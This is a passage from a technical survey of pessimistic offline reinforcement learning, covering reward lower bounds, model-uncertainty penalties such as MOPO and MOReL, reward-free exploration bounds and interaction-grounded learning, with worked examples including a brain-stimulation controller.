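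Zhu and colleagues argue that semi-coverage becomes more likely as unlabeled data grows, which is true if the new data contains new behavior. The stimulator's record, for example, contains at most 31 amplitude changes. If the neural signals take five seconds to settle after each change, at most 155 of the record's 19,200 seconds show unsettled signals. A policy that switches every five seconds would spend nearly all its time with unsettled signals, so its coverage ratio is at least 124. Recording for another five hours in ten-minute blocks would hardly change the ratio.

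### The regret bound

Theorem 1 of Zhu and colleagues applies to SPL with fitted Q-iteration. Let B* be the largest coverage ratio of the best policy in the labeled data, and B the largest ratio of any policy in all the data. The average regret is at most the sum of four terms:

- 2γᴷV_max / (1 − γ), for stopping after K rounds of Q-iteration
- 2αR_max / (1 − γ)², for pairs where the reward bound fails
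- c√B* · ‖r − r_low‖ / (1 − γ)², for the gap between the true reward and the bound
- cV_max · √( B · ln n · [ln(|F||Q|) + ln n] / n ) / (1 − γ)², for errors in fitting the Q-function

V_max is R_max/(1 − γ), c is a constant, and n is the total number of transitions. |F| and |Q| are the numbers of candidate reward functions and Q-functions, both finite under the theorem's assumptions.

The first term shrinks with computing time alone, but slowly. At γ = 0.99, it is still 131 R_max after 500 rounds, the most Zhu and colleagues allowed in their synthetic experiment, and it takes about 985 rounds to fall to R_max.

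The third term uses the root-mean-square gap over the labeled data. With infinite unlabeled data, enough rounds and a small enough α, only this term remains, so a tighter bound should lead to a better policy. It has the same role as the gap in the central inequality but is divided by 1 − γ twice instead of once, so at γ = 0.99 it is 100 times as large for the same error, before counting c.

The fourth term shrinks as unlabeled data accumulates. Adding 19,200 transitions to 160 reduces it by a factor of about 11, ignoring logarithms. The extra factor of ln n accounts for dependence between successive transitions. Zhu and colleagues also assume that this dependence decays exponentially with time, and that applying the recursion to any candidate Q-function gives another candidate.

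The proof also assumes that every possible starting state has positive probability under a reference distribution. The constant c contains the factor 1/√p, where p is the smallest of these probabilities. With 10,000 states, this factor is at least 100. The stimulator's state consists of five continuous numbers, so no single state has positive probability, the factor is infinite, and the theorem as proved doesn't cover the stimulator.

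### Is pointwise validity enough?

Zhu and colleagues require their reward bound to hold only pointwise, but the learned policy depends on that bound and tends to favor pairs where the bound fails. The proof in their appendix does not handle this dependence correctly.

Let F(π) be the fraction of time a policy π spends at pairs where the bound fails. For any policy fixed in advance, the average of F(π) over possible datasets is at most α. The theorem depends on the average of F(π̂), where π̂ is the learned policy. The proof replaces this average with the largest average for any fixed policy, which is at most α.

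That step would be correct if π̂ were chosen without looking at the data. In the earlier example with 100 equally good actions, every fixed choice has an average F of 0.05, but the action with the highest bound has an average F above 0.99. The theorems for fitted Q-iteration and for the model-based version of SPL both rely on this step.

The coverage assumption offers a repair. No policy can spend more than B times as large a share of its time at failed pairs as those pairs' share of the data. This is true of all policies at once, including the learned one. Failed pairs make up at most α of the data on average, so F(π̂) averages at most αB. A failed bound can overstate the reward by at most 2R_max, so the third bracket in the earlier split of the regret is on average at most

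2αB · R_max / (1 − γ)

This replaces the second term of the theorem. It is larger than the published term whenever B exceeds 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99.

Pointwise validity is therefore enough in principle, but α has to be small compared with 1/B. The stimulator's ratio is at least 124, so keeping the charge down to R_max requires α ≤ 0.00004. The margin would then be about four standard errors instead of two, and I doubt that a normal approximation based on 160 scores is reliable that far into the tail. The repair also shows why a policy choosing among many pairs needs a stricter bound. If there were a thousand pairs, and for each one some policy could spend all its time there, B would be at least 1,000.

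### Results in simulation

The earlier small grid experiment, in which pessimistic labels beat plain predictions, is weak evidence for this kind of bound. Zhu and colleagues set the margin at about twice the standard deviation of the recorded rewards at each state-action pair, not twice the standard error of their average. A pair recorded only once therefore got no penalty. Moves that missed the goal got a large penalty because the experiment gave them much noisier rewards. The learner may have done well by avoiding noisy rewards, which in this grid meant moving toward the goal.

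Zhu and colleagues tested the methods in a synthetic environment with two continuous state variables and three actions. In one version, the labeled data came from a random policy. In the other, they removed 80 percent of the labeled transitions with suboptimal actions. Over 100 repetitions, SPL and PDS generally had the lowest regret, ahead of plain prediction and learning from the labeled data alone. SPL did better than PDS as the amount of labeled or unlabeled data grew.

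Zhu and colleagues attribute SPL's advantage over PDS to its use of unlabeled data to measure uncertainty. That explanation doesn't fit this environment, because the average reward is exactly linear in the features they used. In large samples, the forest therefore adds nothing, and the unlabeled data can't shrink a correctly measured margin.

A likelier cause is that PDS adds pessimism about values, which is unnecessary when the data covers everything. Zhu and colleagues also filtered the unlabeled data, keeping only the pairs with the smallest margins, 90 percent of them in the first version and 30 percent in the second. Discarding 70 percent protects the learner from badly estimated rewards, but it makes semi-coverage harder to achieve.

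UDS's regret rose as unlabeled data was added to a fixed set of 32 labels. As the labeled fraction falls, UDS shrinks the differences between actions, so chance differences in how often each action was labeled can outweigh them. Zhu and colleagues also ran UDS with fitted Q-iteration instead of the conservative learner Yu and colleagues used.

For three simulated robots, the hopper, the walker and the two-legged half-cheetah, the labeled data consisted of 10,000 expert transitions. The unlabeled data was recorded while another policy trained to either a medium or an expert level. The base learner followed MOPO, which trains a policy partly on transitions generated by a learned model of the environment.

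SPL had the highest return in most cases. It clearly beat UDS and learning from the labels alone, but its lead over plain prediction was less consistent. Zhu and colleagues left PDS out of this comparison. They report averages over 100 repetitions in the main text but over five random seeds in the appendix, which makes small differences hard to judge. The labeled and unlabeled data also came from very different behavior, so the statistical argument for the bound doesn't apply. SPL's success suggests that a rough penalty can be useful even when how often the bound holds is unknown.

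### Results for brain stimulation

Zhu and colleagues repeated the simulated stimulation session and the training 200 times. All methods used fitted Q-iteration. Rewards are negative, so a return closer to zero is better.

| Method | Data used | Average return | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| UDS | All | −1205 | 0.3 |
| Recorded rewards | Labeled only | −1198 | 0.3 |
| Pessimistic rewards | Labeled only | −1179 | 1.7 |
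| Plain prediction | All | −1166 | 2.3 |
| PDS | All | −1142 | 0.9 |
| SPL | All | −1124 | 0.8 |

Pessimism about the reward improved the return by 19 when the learner had only the labeled data. With all the data, SPL's return was 42 higher than plain prediction's. This fits the view that pessimism matters more when the learner can reach many states whose rewards it has to guess. UDS did slightly worse than ignoring the unlabeled data.

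SPL's lead of 18 over PDS is many times the standard error. Zhu and colleagues attribute it to the random choice of amplitude and the large amount of unlabeled data, which made caution about the Q-function unnecessary. A record from a device with a fixed program would probably be less favorable to SPL, since it might contain only one amplitude in many states.

The simulation may also favor SPL because Zhu and colleagues used one random forest to generate the "true" rewards and another as SPL's flexible model, so the model had the right form for the rewards it was predicting. A real patient's slowness may depend on things that neither forest can represent. The small standard errors reflect only the variation between simulated sessions, and they would be just as small if the simulator described this patient badly.

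## Charging uncertainty about the environment to the reward

Even when the reward is known exactly, a learner can be wrong about where its actions lead. SPL does not penalize these errors and relies on plentiful unlabeled data to keep them small. The alternative is to learn a model of the environment from the recorded transitions, estimate how wrong the model could be at each state-action pair, and subtract a corresponding penalty from the reward. If the penalty is large enough, the penalized return the model predicts for a policy never exceeds the policy's true return.

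### From one wrong step to a wrong return

In *MOPO*, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) work out how large the penalty has to be. Let P̂ be the learned transition rule and Ĵ(π) the return of a policy π when transitions follow P̂. The reward r is the same in the model and in the real environment.

To compare Ĵ(π) with the true return J(π), imagine a run whose first j transitions follow the model and whose later ones follow the real environment. At j = 0 its expected return is J(π), and as j grows it approaches Ĵ(π). Raising j by one replaces a single real transition with a modeled one, which changes the expected return by

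γʲ⁺¹ · E[ Σ ( P̂(s′|s,a) − P(s′|s,a) ) · V^π(s′) ]

where the sum runs over next states s′, and (s,a) is the pair that the run reaches after j steps in the model. Adding up these changes for every j gives

Ĵ(π) − J(π) = γ / (1 − γ) · E[ Σ ( P̂(s′|s,a) − P(s′|s,a) ) · V^π(s′) ]

with the average taken over the occupancy of π in the model.

The learner can't compute the right-hand side, because it knows neither P nor the true value V^π. But if no reward is larger in size than r_max, no value is larger than r_max/(1 − γ). Let u(s,a) be an upper limit on the model's total error at a pair, Σ |P̂(s′|s,a) − P(s′|s,a)|. The penalized reward is then

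r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) − λ·u(s,a), with λ = γ·r_max / (1 − γ)

and J̃(π), the return that the model predicts under r̃, is at most J(π) for every policy. Unlike J_low, which is a return in the real environment, J̃ can be calculated before anyone tries the policy.

A guarantee for the learned policy π̂ follows in three steps. Write U(π) for the total discounted u that π collects in the model. If π̂ is the best policy under r̃ in the model, then for any other policy π

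J(π̂) ≥ J̃(π̂) ≥ J̃(π) ≥ J(π) − 2λ·U(π)

The penalty counts twice because the model may already underestimate π's return by λ·U(π) before the learner subtracts the penalty. If π is the behavior policy, U(π) should be small, so the learned policy should do at least about as well as it.

At γ = 0.99, λ is 99 r_max, so a total error of 0.01 at a state-action pair gives a penalty of 0.99 r_max, nearly the largest possible reward. The penalty is this large because one mispredicted step could leave the policy in a bad state permanently. A milder version assumes that similar states have similar values, so the penalty is small when the predicted state is close to the true one. Yu and colleagues prefer the larger penalty in their theory because this assumption is generally impossible to verify.

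### A two-step example

Suppose a robot has two steps to make a delivery. It first takes either a corridor or a shortcut, then earns a reward of 1 if it has arrived or 0 if it is stuck. The rewards are known and undiscounted, so an error in the predicted chance of arriving causes an equal error in the predicted return. Each penalty in the table is the recorded arrival rate minus its 95 percent lower bound.

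| Route | Recorded arrivals | Predicted return | Penalty | Penalized return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 360 of 400 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Shortcut | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.60 |

The reward is certain, so a lower bound on the reward alone would change nothing, and the learner would take the shortcut and earn 0.60 on average. Subtracting the penalties from the first step's reward makes the learner choose the corridor, which earns 0.88.

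### Ending the run where the model is unreliable

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) instead divides state-action pairs into known and unknown. A pair counts as known if the method can guarantee that the model's transition probabilities there are within a total variation distance η of the true ones. Total variation is half the total error above. Every unknown pair leads to an artificial end state, HALT, where the policy receives −κ at each step forever. Known pairs keep their reward and their modeled transitions.

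In the example, the shortcut would be unknown. With κ = 1 it has a return of −1, and the learner takes the corridor. But the corridor keeps its predicted return of 0.90, which is above the true 0.88. MOReL's lower bound is therefore only approximate. Apart from errors about the starting state, a policy's return in the pessimistic model can exceed its true return by up to

2γη·R_max / (1 − γ)²

At γ = 0.99 and η = 0.01, this allowance is 198 R_max, while two returns can differ by at most 200 R_max. Reducing the allowance to R_max requires a tolerance η of about 0.00005.

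The boundary also makes the model underestimate the value of policies that cross it. If T is the time at which a policy first reaches an unknown pair, the underestimate is at most 2R_max/(1 − γ) times the average of γᵀ. At γ = 0.99, this bound is 200 R_max if the policy starts at an unknown pair but only 1.3 R_max if it takes 500 steps to get there. With unlimited data, the regret bound consists only of this term for the best policy and the planner's error.

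Kidambi and colleagues prove that some loss from missing data is unavoidable. If the best policy spends 0.1 percent of its time at state-action pairs missing from the data, there is an environment in which every offline learner loses at least about 0.5 R_max. MOReL's guarantee in that case allows a loss of up to 20 R_max.

MOPO's gradual penalty lets a policy pass through states with little data and return to familiar ones if the gain is large enough, whereas MOReL ends the run. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also ends runs at uncertain pairs, but gives zero reward from then on. Zero is pessimistic only if rewards are never negative. The brain stimulator's rewards are always negative, so a zero-reward end state would teach the policy to seek out the states where the model is most uncertain, much as the delivery robot learned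 to switch itself off.

### Results with neural networks

Neither method can guarantee a neural network's accuracy, so both use rough substitutes in practice. MOPO trains several networks to predict the mean and spread of the next state. It uses the largest predicted spread as u and leaves λ to the user. The penalty is therefore large for noisy transitions even when the data cover them well, and small when the networks predict the wrong next state with little spread. MOReL trains four networks and counts a state-action pair as unknown if any two of their predictions differ by more than a chosen threshold.

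The table gives scores on the D4RL scale for four of twelve datasets. The unpenalized learner is the method on which MOPO builds.

| Robot | Data | Unpenalized model | MOPO | MOReL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Medium | 4.9 | 28.0 | 95.4 |
| Hopper | Medium and expert | 56.0 | 23.7 | 108.7 |
| Walker | Medium and expert | 7.6 | 44.6 | 95.6 |
| Half-cheetah | Medium replay | 47.3 | 53.1 | 40.2 |

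The penalty improved the average score on eleven of the twelve datasets. The exception was the hopper with medium and expert data, where imitating the recorded actions scored 111.9. MOReL averaged 64.4 over all twelve, compared with 36.6 for MOPO and 54.9 for Conservative Q-Learning, but MOPO did better on all four half-cheetah datasets.

These scores don't show whether a boundary works better than a gradual penalty, because the two methods also train their policies differently. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) offers a framework in which researchers can combine MOPO's penalty with MOReL's pessimistic model, which would allow a cleaner comparison.

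Kidambi and colleagues also tracked the return in the pessimistic model and the true return during training on four simulated robots. The model's return never substantially exceeded the true return. This is much better than the theorem guarantees, but it covers only the policies produced during training.

### Penalizing both the reward and the transitions

The basic theory of MOPO and MOReL assumes a known reward. Yu and colleagues suggest treating an unknown reward as part of the next state, so that one penalty covers both, and *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) analyzes a version of MOReL that learns the reward as well. Zhu and colleagues instead add a second penalty to SPL's lower-bound reward. They call this extension pessimistic pseudo labeling (PPL):

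r_PPL(s,a) = r_low(s,a) − z · γV_max · Σ |P̂(s′|s,a) − P(s′|s,a)|

Since V_max is R_max/(1 − γ), the multiplier is MOPO's λ times the normal quantile z. The formula contains the true transition rule P, so a learner has to estimate the sum, which is harder than estimating the error in a reward.

In return, PPL relaxes semi-coverage by requiring the labeled and unlabeled data together to cover only the best policy instead of every policy. The condition on the labels already guarantees this, because the labeled data is part of the combined data. In the stimulator's record, one transition in 121 has a score, so the best policy's coverage ratio in all the data is at most 121 times its ratio in the labeled data.

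The theorem for PPL includes a charge for failed bounds of

α(2R_max + γ|S|V_max) / (1 − γ)²

where |S| is the number of states. With 100 states and γ = 0.99, α has to be about 0.00000001 to bring this charge down to R_max. With continuous states the charge is infinite, so the theorem gives no guarantee for the stimulator.

Zhu and colleagues compared the two methods in simulation while varying the policy that produced the unlabeled data. PPL earned more reward when that policy was close to optimal, and SPL earned more when it was close to random. A likely reason is that random data includes every action often enough for the model to be accurate, so a further penalty mostly distorts the ranking. Data from a nearly optimal policy includes few examples of other actions, and the model's mistakes about them can lead SPL to a worse policy.

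Results on the three-by-three grid, with unlabeled data from random exploration, support this explanation. A learner given the true transition rule did only slightly better than SPL, and its lead shrank quickly as the unlabeled data grew.

### Collecting data before the reward exists

A learned model can also help when the reward changes after the data is collected. Yu and colleagues took recordings of a half-cheetah learning to run and replaced the rewards with rewards for jumping while running. MOPO reached a return of 4,017, compared with 2,971 for the unpenalized model and 1,809 for the best recorded episode. The recordings happened to contain the data needed for the new task. Reward-free exploration is the problem of collecting data that will be good enough for whatever reward is chosen later.

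Jin and colleagues, whose paper introduced the problem, let the learner explore for K episodes of H steps each. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the policy that the learner later finds for a given reward must have a regret of at most ε. As *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) writes the requirement,

Pr( for all reward functions r, regret under r ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

In reward-free exploration, the dataset must be representative enough to serve every reward function at once, including any that an adversary designs after seeing the data. Reward-agnostic exploration only has to cover a limited list of reward functions that were fixed without looking at the data, although the learner didn't know them while exploring.

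The reward-agnostic guarantee is enough for a neurologist who writes down five possible objectives before the recording begins. It no longer applies if the neurologist trains a policy, dislikes the result and revises the objective, because the revised reward depends on the data.

Jin and colleagues' method explores using artificial rewards. For each state and step, it gives a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise, and runs a standard algorithm to learn how to get there. It then collects data with a random mixture of the resulting policies. For any state that is not too hard to reach, no policy's coverage ratio exceeds 2SAH, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, and H the horizon. The exploration thus provides the full coverage that offline methods usually have to assume.

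With such data, Jin and colleagues don't need pessimism. They estimate the transition probabilities by counting and choose the best policy for the estimated environment.

### Planning pessimistically for a given reward

Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, need fewer episodes because they plan pessimistically. Once the reward is known, they run a form of pessimistic value iteration on the gathered data, using the given reward instead of an estimate.

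The lower bound in this setting is on value. The reward is given rather than estimated, so the penalty b_h(s,a) covers only uncertainty about which state the action leads to.

As in other forms of pessimistic value iteration, regret depends on the penalties along the best policy's path. The learner can't know that path while exploring, because it depends on the reward. Li and colleagues therefore choose a mixture of policies that covers every possible path reasonably well. For any policy, they divide its occupancy by the mixture's occupancy at each state-action pair and step, and keep the sum of these ratios below about 2HSA. The regret is then at most about H·√(HSA/K), ignoring logarithms, so guaranteeing regret of at most ε requires K to be about H³SA/ε².

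The penalty for a pair with n recorded visits at step h is

b_h(s,a) = √( c·L·Var(V̂_{h+1}) / n ) + c·L·H / n

with a maximum of H. Here c is a constant, V̂_{h+1} is the pessimistic value at the next step, and the variance is taken over the estimated next states. For a fixed list of rewards, L is log(HSA/δ). For arbitrary rewards, L is S times as large, so with 100 states the first term is ten times as large and the second a hundred times.

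Suppose, for example, that an action leads to 100 next states with equal probability and the data contains 1,000 trials of it. If someone assigns a value of 1 to 50 of those states and 0 to the rest before seeing the data, the estimated average value has a standard error of 0.016. If they instead see the data first and assign 1 to exactly the states that came up more than ten times, the estimate will be about 0.12 too high, nearly eight times that standard error.

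When the reward is fixed, Li and colleagues arrange the calculation so that V̂_{h+1} is independent of the transitions recorded at step h, and the penalty only has to cover the error for one value function. If the reward can be arbitrary, the penalty has to cover the error for every possible value function. The proof uses a fine grid over these functions and applies a correction for multiple tests, like Bonferroni's. The number of grid points grows exponentially with S, so its logarithm grows in proportion to S.

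MOPO's theoretical penalty makes a similar tradeoff. It depends on the reward only through r_max, so one set of penalties is valid for every reward up to that size. But the penalty has to cover the total error in an estimated distribution over S next states, which is typically around √(S/n), so it is larger than a single fixed reward requires. Li and colleagues' penalties depend on V̂_{h+1}, so the learner must recompute them for each new reward.

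### How many episodes exploration takes

Jin and colleagues proved that reward-free exploration needs at least about H²S²A/ε² episodes, and left open whether a smaller number of fixed rewards could remove one factor of S. Li and colleagues showed that it can, but only at very high accuracy, because their method first uses many episodes to estimate where policies go. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) greatly relaxes this restriction. According to *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the additional term in Ridel and Cohen's bound is about H⁴S²A/ε.

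The table compares the main terms, ignoring constants and logarithms. The last column shows how small ε must be before the main term exceeds the additional terms in a tiny problem with 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, where returns range from 0 to 10.

| Result | Rewards covered | Main term | Dominates when ε is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Any | H⁵S²A/ε² | 0.0001 |
| Li and colleagues | Any | H³S²A/ε² | 0.00000004 |
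| Li and colleagues | Fixed list | H³SA/ε² | 0.00000001 |
| Ridel and Cohen | Fixed list | H³SA/ε² | 0.01 |

At ε = 0.01, the main term alone is 200 million episodes for a fixed list. The guarantees are worst-case, and an actual learner may need far fewer episodes, so the formulas are more useful for comparing problems than for planning an experiment.

A learner that knows its single reward from the start also needs about H³SA/ε² episodes. At high enough accuracy, not knowing a short list of rewards in advance therefore increases the number of episodes by little more than logarithmic factors. Preparing for every reward increases it by a further factor of S, and Ridel and Cohen prove a lower bound that closes the remaining gap for this case.

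Jin and colleagues say their results also apply when the learner must observe the rewards itself, because visiting every important pair often enough to learn its transitions is enough to learn its reward too. That holds only if each visit reveals a reward. The brain stimulator records about 120 transitions for every score, so it can collect plenty of data on where its actions lead and still have little on their rewards.

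## Decoding a lower bound from feedback when reward is never observed

The brain stimulator receives a score every two minutes, whereas a news site receives none. The site records whether a reader clicks, comments or leaves, but not whether the reader was glad to have seen the article. Clicks are a poor substitute for a score. *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which users clicked on news articles they strongly disliked 15 percent of the time.

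Xie and colleagues named this problem interaction-grounded learning. In each round, the learner receives a context x (the reader), chooses one of K actions a (the articles) and receives feedback y, but the reward, which is 1 or 0, stays hidden. The true reward r(x,a) is the average of this hidden reward for that reader and article. The learner gathers its own data, so thin coverage is less of a problem than in offline learning.

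### What makes a hidden reward recoverable

*Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback* (Xie, Saran and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons why the problem has no solution without further assumptions. First, if the feedback merely repeats the context and the action, it adds no information, and every reward function fits the data equally well. Second, informative feedback can still be ambiguous. Readers might smile when pleased, or they might smile when annoyed and have the opposite tastes. The same articles produce the same smiles in both cases, but the best policy in one is the worst in the other.

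To deal with the first problem, researchers restrict what the feedback can depend on besides the reward.

| Source | Feedback may also depend on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues (2021) | Nothing | All readers react alike to all articles they enjoy |
| Xie and colleagues (2022) | The action | A brain scan also registers the number shown on a screen |
| Maghakian and colleagues (2022) | The context | Each reader has a personal way of showing pleasure |

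They deal with the second problem by assuming that random actions usually fail, so success is the rarer outcome. The 2021 method requires random actions to earn much less than the best policy. This is impossible with only two actions, because a random choice then earns at least half as much as the best policy.

Sorting the feedback into groups and treating the rarest group as success is not enough. Xie and colleagues construct ten tasks, each with ten actions, in which the feedback is a picture of a digit. In task 3, for example, success produces a 3 and failure any other digit. A random learner succeeds a tenth of the time, so all ten digits appear equally often in every task. The tasks differ only in how the digits depend on the context and the action.

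### Guessing the action from the feedback

Maghakian and colleagues' assumption suggests a way to use the action, which here is the article shown. If a reader's reaction depends only on whether the article pleased them, it can help someone guess which article they saw only by revealing whether it pleased them. A sign of pleasure points to the few articles this reader tends to like, while a sign of displeasure points weakly to all the others.

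Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward*, turned this idea into a lower bound with a guarantee. They assume that the context and feedback together determine the hidden reward exactly, although the learner doesn't know how. Suppose the learner picks each action with probability 1/K. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the action was a, given the context and the feedback, is

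h_a(x,y) = r(x,a) / Σ r(x,a′) if the hidden reward was 1

h_a(x,y) = (1 − r(x,a)) / (K − Σ r(x,a′)) if the hidden reward was 0

where the sums run over all K actions. The method also needs two known constants, α and θ. For every context, the true rewards of all the actions must add up to at most α, which is less than K/2, and the best action must have a true reward of at least θ. Finally, θ/α must be greater than 1/(K − α).

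Take a reader with four articles to choose from, α = 1.5 and θ = 0.9:

| Article | True reward | h if pleased | h if not pleased | Average decoded reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0 |

The simplest decoder gives a reward of 1 if h for the action taken is at least θ/α (0.6 here), and 0 otherwise.

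The decoded reward never exceeds the hidden one. If the hidden reward is 0, the numerator of h is at most 1 and the denominator is at least K − α. Then h is at most 1/(K − α) = 0.4, which is below the threshold, so the decoded reward is also 0.

At the best action, the decoded reward equals the hidden reward. If the hidden reward is 1, the numerator is at least θ and the denominator is at most α, so h reaches the threshold and the decoded reward is 1. If the hidden reward is 0, the decoded reward is also 0, as just shown.

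Averaging over rounds gives a lower-bound reward r_low(x,a) whose gap is zero at the best action. Write J(π) for a policy's average true reward per round and J_low(π) for its average decoded reward. If π̂ has the highest J_low, then

J(π̂) ≥ J_low(π̂) ≥ J_low(π*) = J(π*)

so π̂ is as good as the best policy π*. The earlier regret bound depended on the gap along the best policy's path, and here that gap is zero. The decoded reward can still be a poor guide to how good a mediocre policy is: always showing article B has a decoded reward of 0 and a true reward of 0.3.

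Maghakian and colleagues had used a simpler rule, which gives a reward whenever h is more than 2/K. With exact probabilities, this rule never overestimates the reward either, but it can miss the best action. If the four true rewards were 0.7, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, feedback from a pleased reader of the best article would give an h of 0.47, below the threshold of 0.5.

### Replacing the step with a ramp

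The learner has to estimate h, so it takes random actions for N rounds and trains a model to predict the action from the context and the feedback. The model outputs K probabilities, and training minimizes their squared distance from a vector with a 1 at the action taken and 0 elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues prove that the average error of the resulting estimate ĥ shrinks in proportion to 1/√N if the true h is among the candidate models.

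A small prediction error can still ruin the simple decoder. When article A pleases the reader, h is exactly 0.6. If the model predicts 0.59, the decoder gives a reward of 0. A's average decoded reward then drops from 0.9 to 0, the same as the other three articles.

Zhang and colleagues replace the step with a ramp. The decoded reward is 0 for predictions below β, rises in a straight line, and stays at 1 from β + σ upward:

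G(v) = (v − β)/σ for v between β and β + σ

with σ = ½ · [ θ/α − 1/(K − α) ] and β = θ/α − σ. In the example, the ramp starts at 0.5 and has a width of 0.1. Predictions of 0.45, 0.53 and 0.70 therefore give rewards of 0, 0.3 and 1.

Both properties still hold, because a displeased reader produces an h of at most 0.4, which is below the start of the ramp, and a pleased reader of the best article produces an h of at least 0.6, where the ramp has reached 1. A prediction of 0.59 now gives a reward of 0.9 instead of 0, so the average for A falls only from 0.9 to 0.81. In general, an error in the prediction changes the decoded reward by at most 1/σ times the error (here, 10 times).

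Putting the step at 0.5, midway between 0.4 and 0.6, would also limit the effect of prediction errors. Only an error of 0.1 or more could then create a false reward or hide the reward of the best action. The share of rounds with such errors is at most ten times the average error, which is the same factor as for the ramp. The simple decoder fails partly because its step is at the very edge of the permitted range. The ramp is still better for the other actions. If one of them has an h near 0.5, tiny errors would switch the step's output between 0 and 1 but barely change the ramp's output.

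With an estimated ĥ, the decoded reward can exceed the true one at some pairs. Zhang and colleagues' proof instead limits the error for whole policies. With high probability, no candidate policy's decoded return on the data exceeds its true return by more than about

(K/σ) · √( log(|H|/δ) / N )

where |H| is the number of candidate models and δ is the allowed failure probability. Since this holds for all candidate policies at once, it covers the one that the learner picks.

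### Learning a policy from decoded rewards

Zhang and colleagues propose two algorithms. The first takes random actions for 2N rounds. It uses half of those rounds to train the action predictor and the other half to find the policy with the highest decoded reward, then follows that policy for the remaining rounds.

Regret in this setting is the total reward lost over all T rounds, including the random ones. The random rounds lose at most 2N, and the later ones lose about T·K/(σ√N), ignoring logarithms. The best balance has N growing as T^(2/3), which gives a regret of about

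T^(2/3) · K^(2/3) · σ^(−2/3)

The average loss per round therefore shrinks as T^(−1/3), and halving it takes eight times as many rounds.

The second algorithm continues to learn after N random rounds. It fits a regression to the decoded rewards and mostly takes the action with the highest predicted reward. It takes any other action with probability 1/(K + γd), where K is the number of actions, d is how far that action's predicted reward falls below the highest, and a larger γ means less exploration. With four actions, γ = 100 and d = 0.2, the probability is about 4 percent. This algorithm has the same T^(2/3) rate because it also needs random rounds to train the predictor. Its proof also assumes that the regression can represent the lower-bound reward as well as the true one.

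Zhang and colleagues tested the algorithms on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The learner guesses the digit in an image. The feedback is an image of the next digit up if the guess is right, or the next digit down if it is wrong. A 5 therefore means success if the original digit was a 4 and failure if it was a 6. Each run had 60,000 rounds and used 5,000 of them to train the predictor. The table shows the percentage of correct guesses on new images, with the standard deviation over four runs.

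| Algorithm | Step | Ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy after random rounds | 72.6 ± 1.5 | 75.9 ± 4.9 |
| Continued learning | 89.4 ± 4.0 | 90.3 ± 3.7 |

Guessing at random would be right 10 percent of the time, so both algorithms clearly learned to decode the feedback. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that the ramp is clearly better than the step, but the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The ramp also has little room to improve on the step in this task, because the exact h is 1 for a right guess and at most 1/9 for a wrong one, and the step positions they tried, between 0.33 and 0.65, are far from both.

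In an earlier experiment on MNIST, Xie and colleagues hid the reward and gave the learner simpler feedback, an image of a 1 for success or a 0 for failure. The learner reached 82.2 percent accuracy, compared with 85.6 percent for one that saw the reward.

Zhang and colleagues' second test used text. For each of 20,000 questions, a large language model wrote one good answer and a much smaller model wrote four bad ones. The large model also simulated the user and was instructed to be satisfied with the good answer and dissatisfied with the bad ones. The learner used 10,000 questions to train the predictor and the other 10,000 to learn which answer to choose. Its average true reward rose during training, and the average decoded reward stayed below it.

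The ramp in this test ran from 0.3 to 0.4. With one good answer out of five, a dissatisfied user produces an h of 0.25, so the bound was valid if the predicted probabilities were exact. But a prediction more than 0.05 too high would give a bad answer some reward. For one good answer, the formula would have started the ramp at 0.625. We also can't tell from the averages whether individual bad answers received too much reward, since underestimates elsewhere may have outweighed the overestimates.

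### When feedback comes after several steps

A booking assistant may ask a question before it makes a reservation, and the customer reacts only at the end. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extends the decoder to such tasks. In a contextual Markov decision process, a context such as the customer's request stays fixed while the learner moves through a series of states. In the paper's setting, the context affects the rewards but not how actions change the state. Each episode has one hidden reward of 1 or 0, whose average depends on the context, the final state and the final action. Given the context, the final state and the hidden reward, the feedback must not depend on any of the actions.

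In each final state, the learner can take a random final action and predict it from the feedback, as before. To reach each final state often enough to do this, the algorithm trains a separate policy for it with an artificial reward for getting there, much as in reward-free exploration. It then drops any state that its policy reaches in less than a fraction 4ε of episodes. With high probability, no policy can reach a dropped state in more than a fraction 6ε of episodes, so ignoring these states loses little reward.

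Another problem is that all actions may have the same reward in some final states. For example, if the assistant has completely misunderstood the request, every possible booking may fail. The feedback then contains no information about the action, so h is 1/K for every action. The same is true when every booking succeeds. The ramp gives a reward of 0 in both cases, which is a valid lower bound but may be far too low.

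The 2026 method requires the designer to supply the average reward c for all such states. Without c, the learner cannot determine whether ending up in one of them is better or worse than ending up elsewhere. In practice, these states are often failures, such as when a chatbot can only answer "I don't know", in which case the designer can set c to 0.

To recognize these states, the decoder uses Δ, the largest difference between any of the K predicted probabilities and 1/K. If the rewards in a state satisfy the earlier conditions on α and θ, the exact Δ is at least

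κ = (Kθ − α) / [ K(K − α) ]

and if all actions have the same reward, it is 0. The decoder gives c when Δ is at most κ/2 and the ramp's value when Δ is at least κ. In between, it moves gradually from one to the other, so small prediction errors still cause only small changes in reward. In the four-article example κ is 0.21, so the decoder gives c up to 0.105 and is halfway to the ramp's value at about 0.158.

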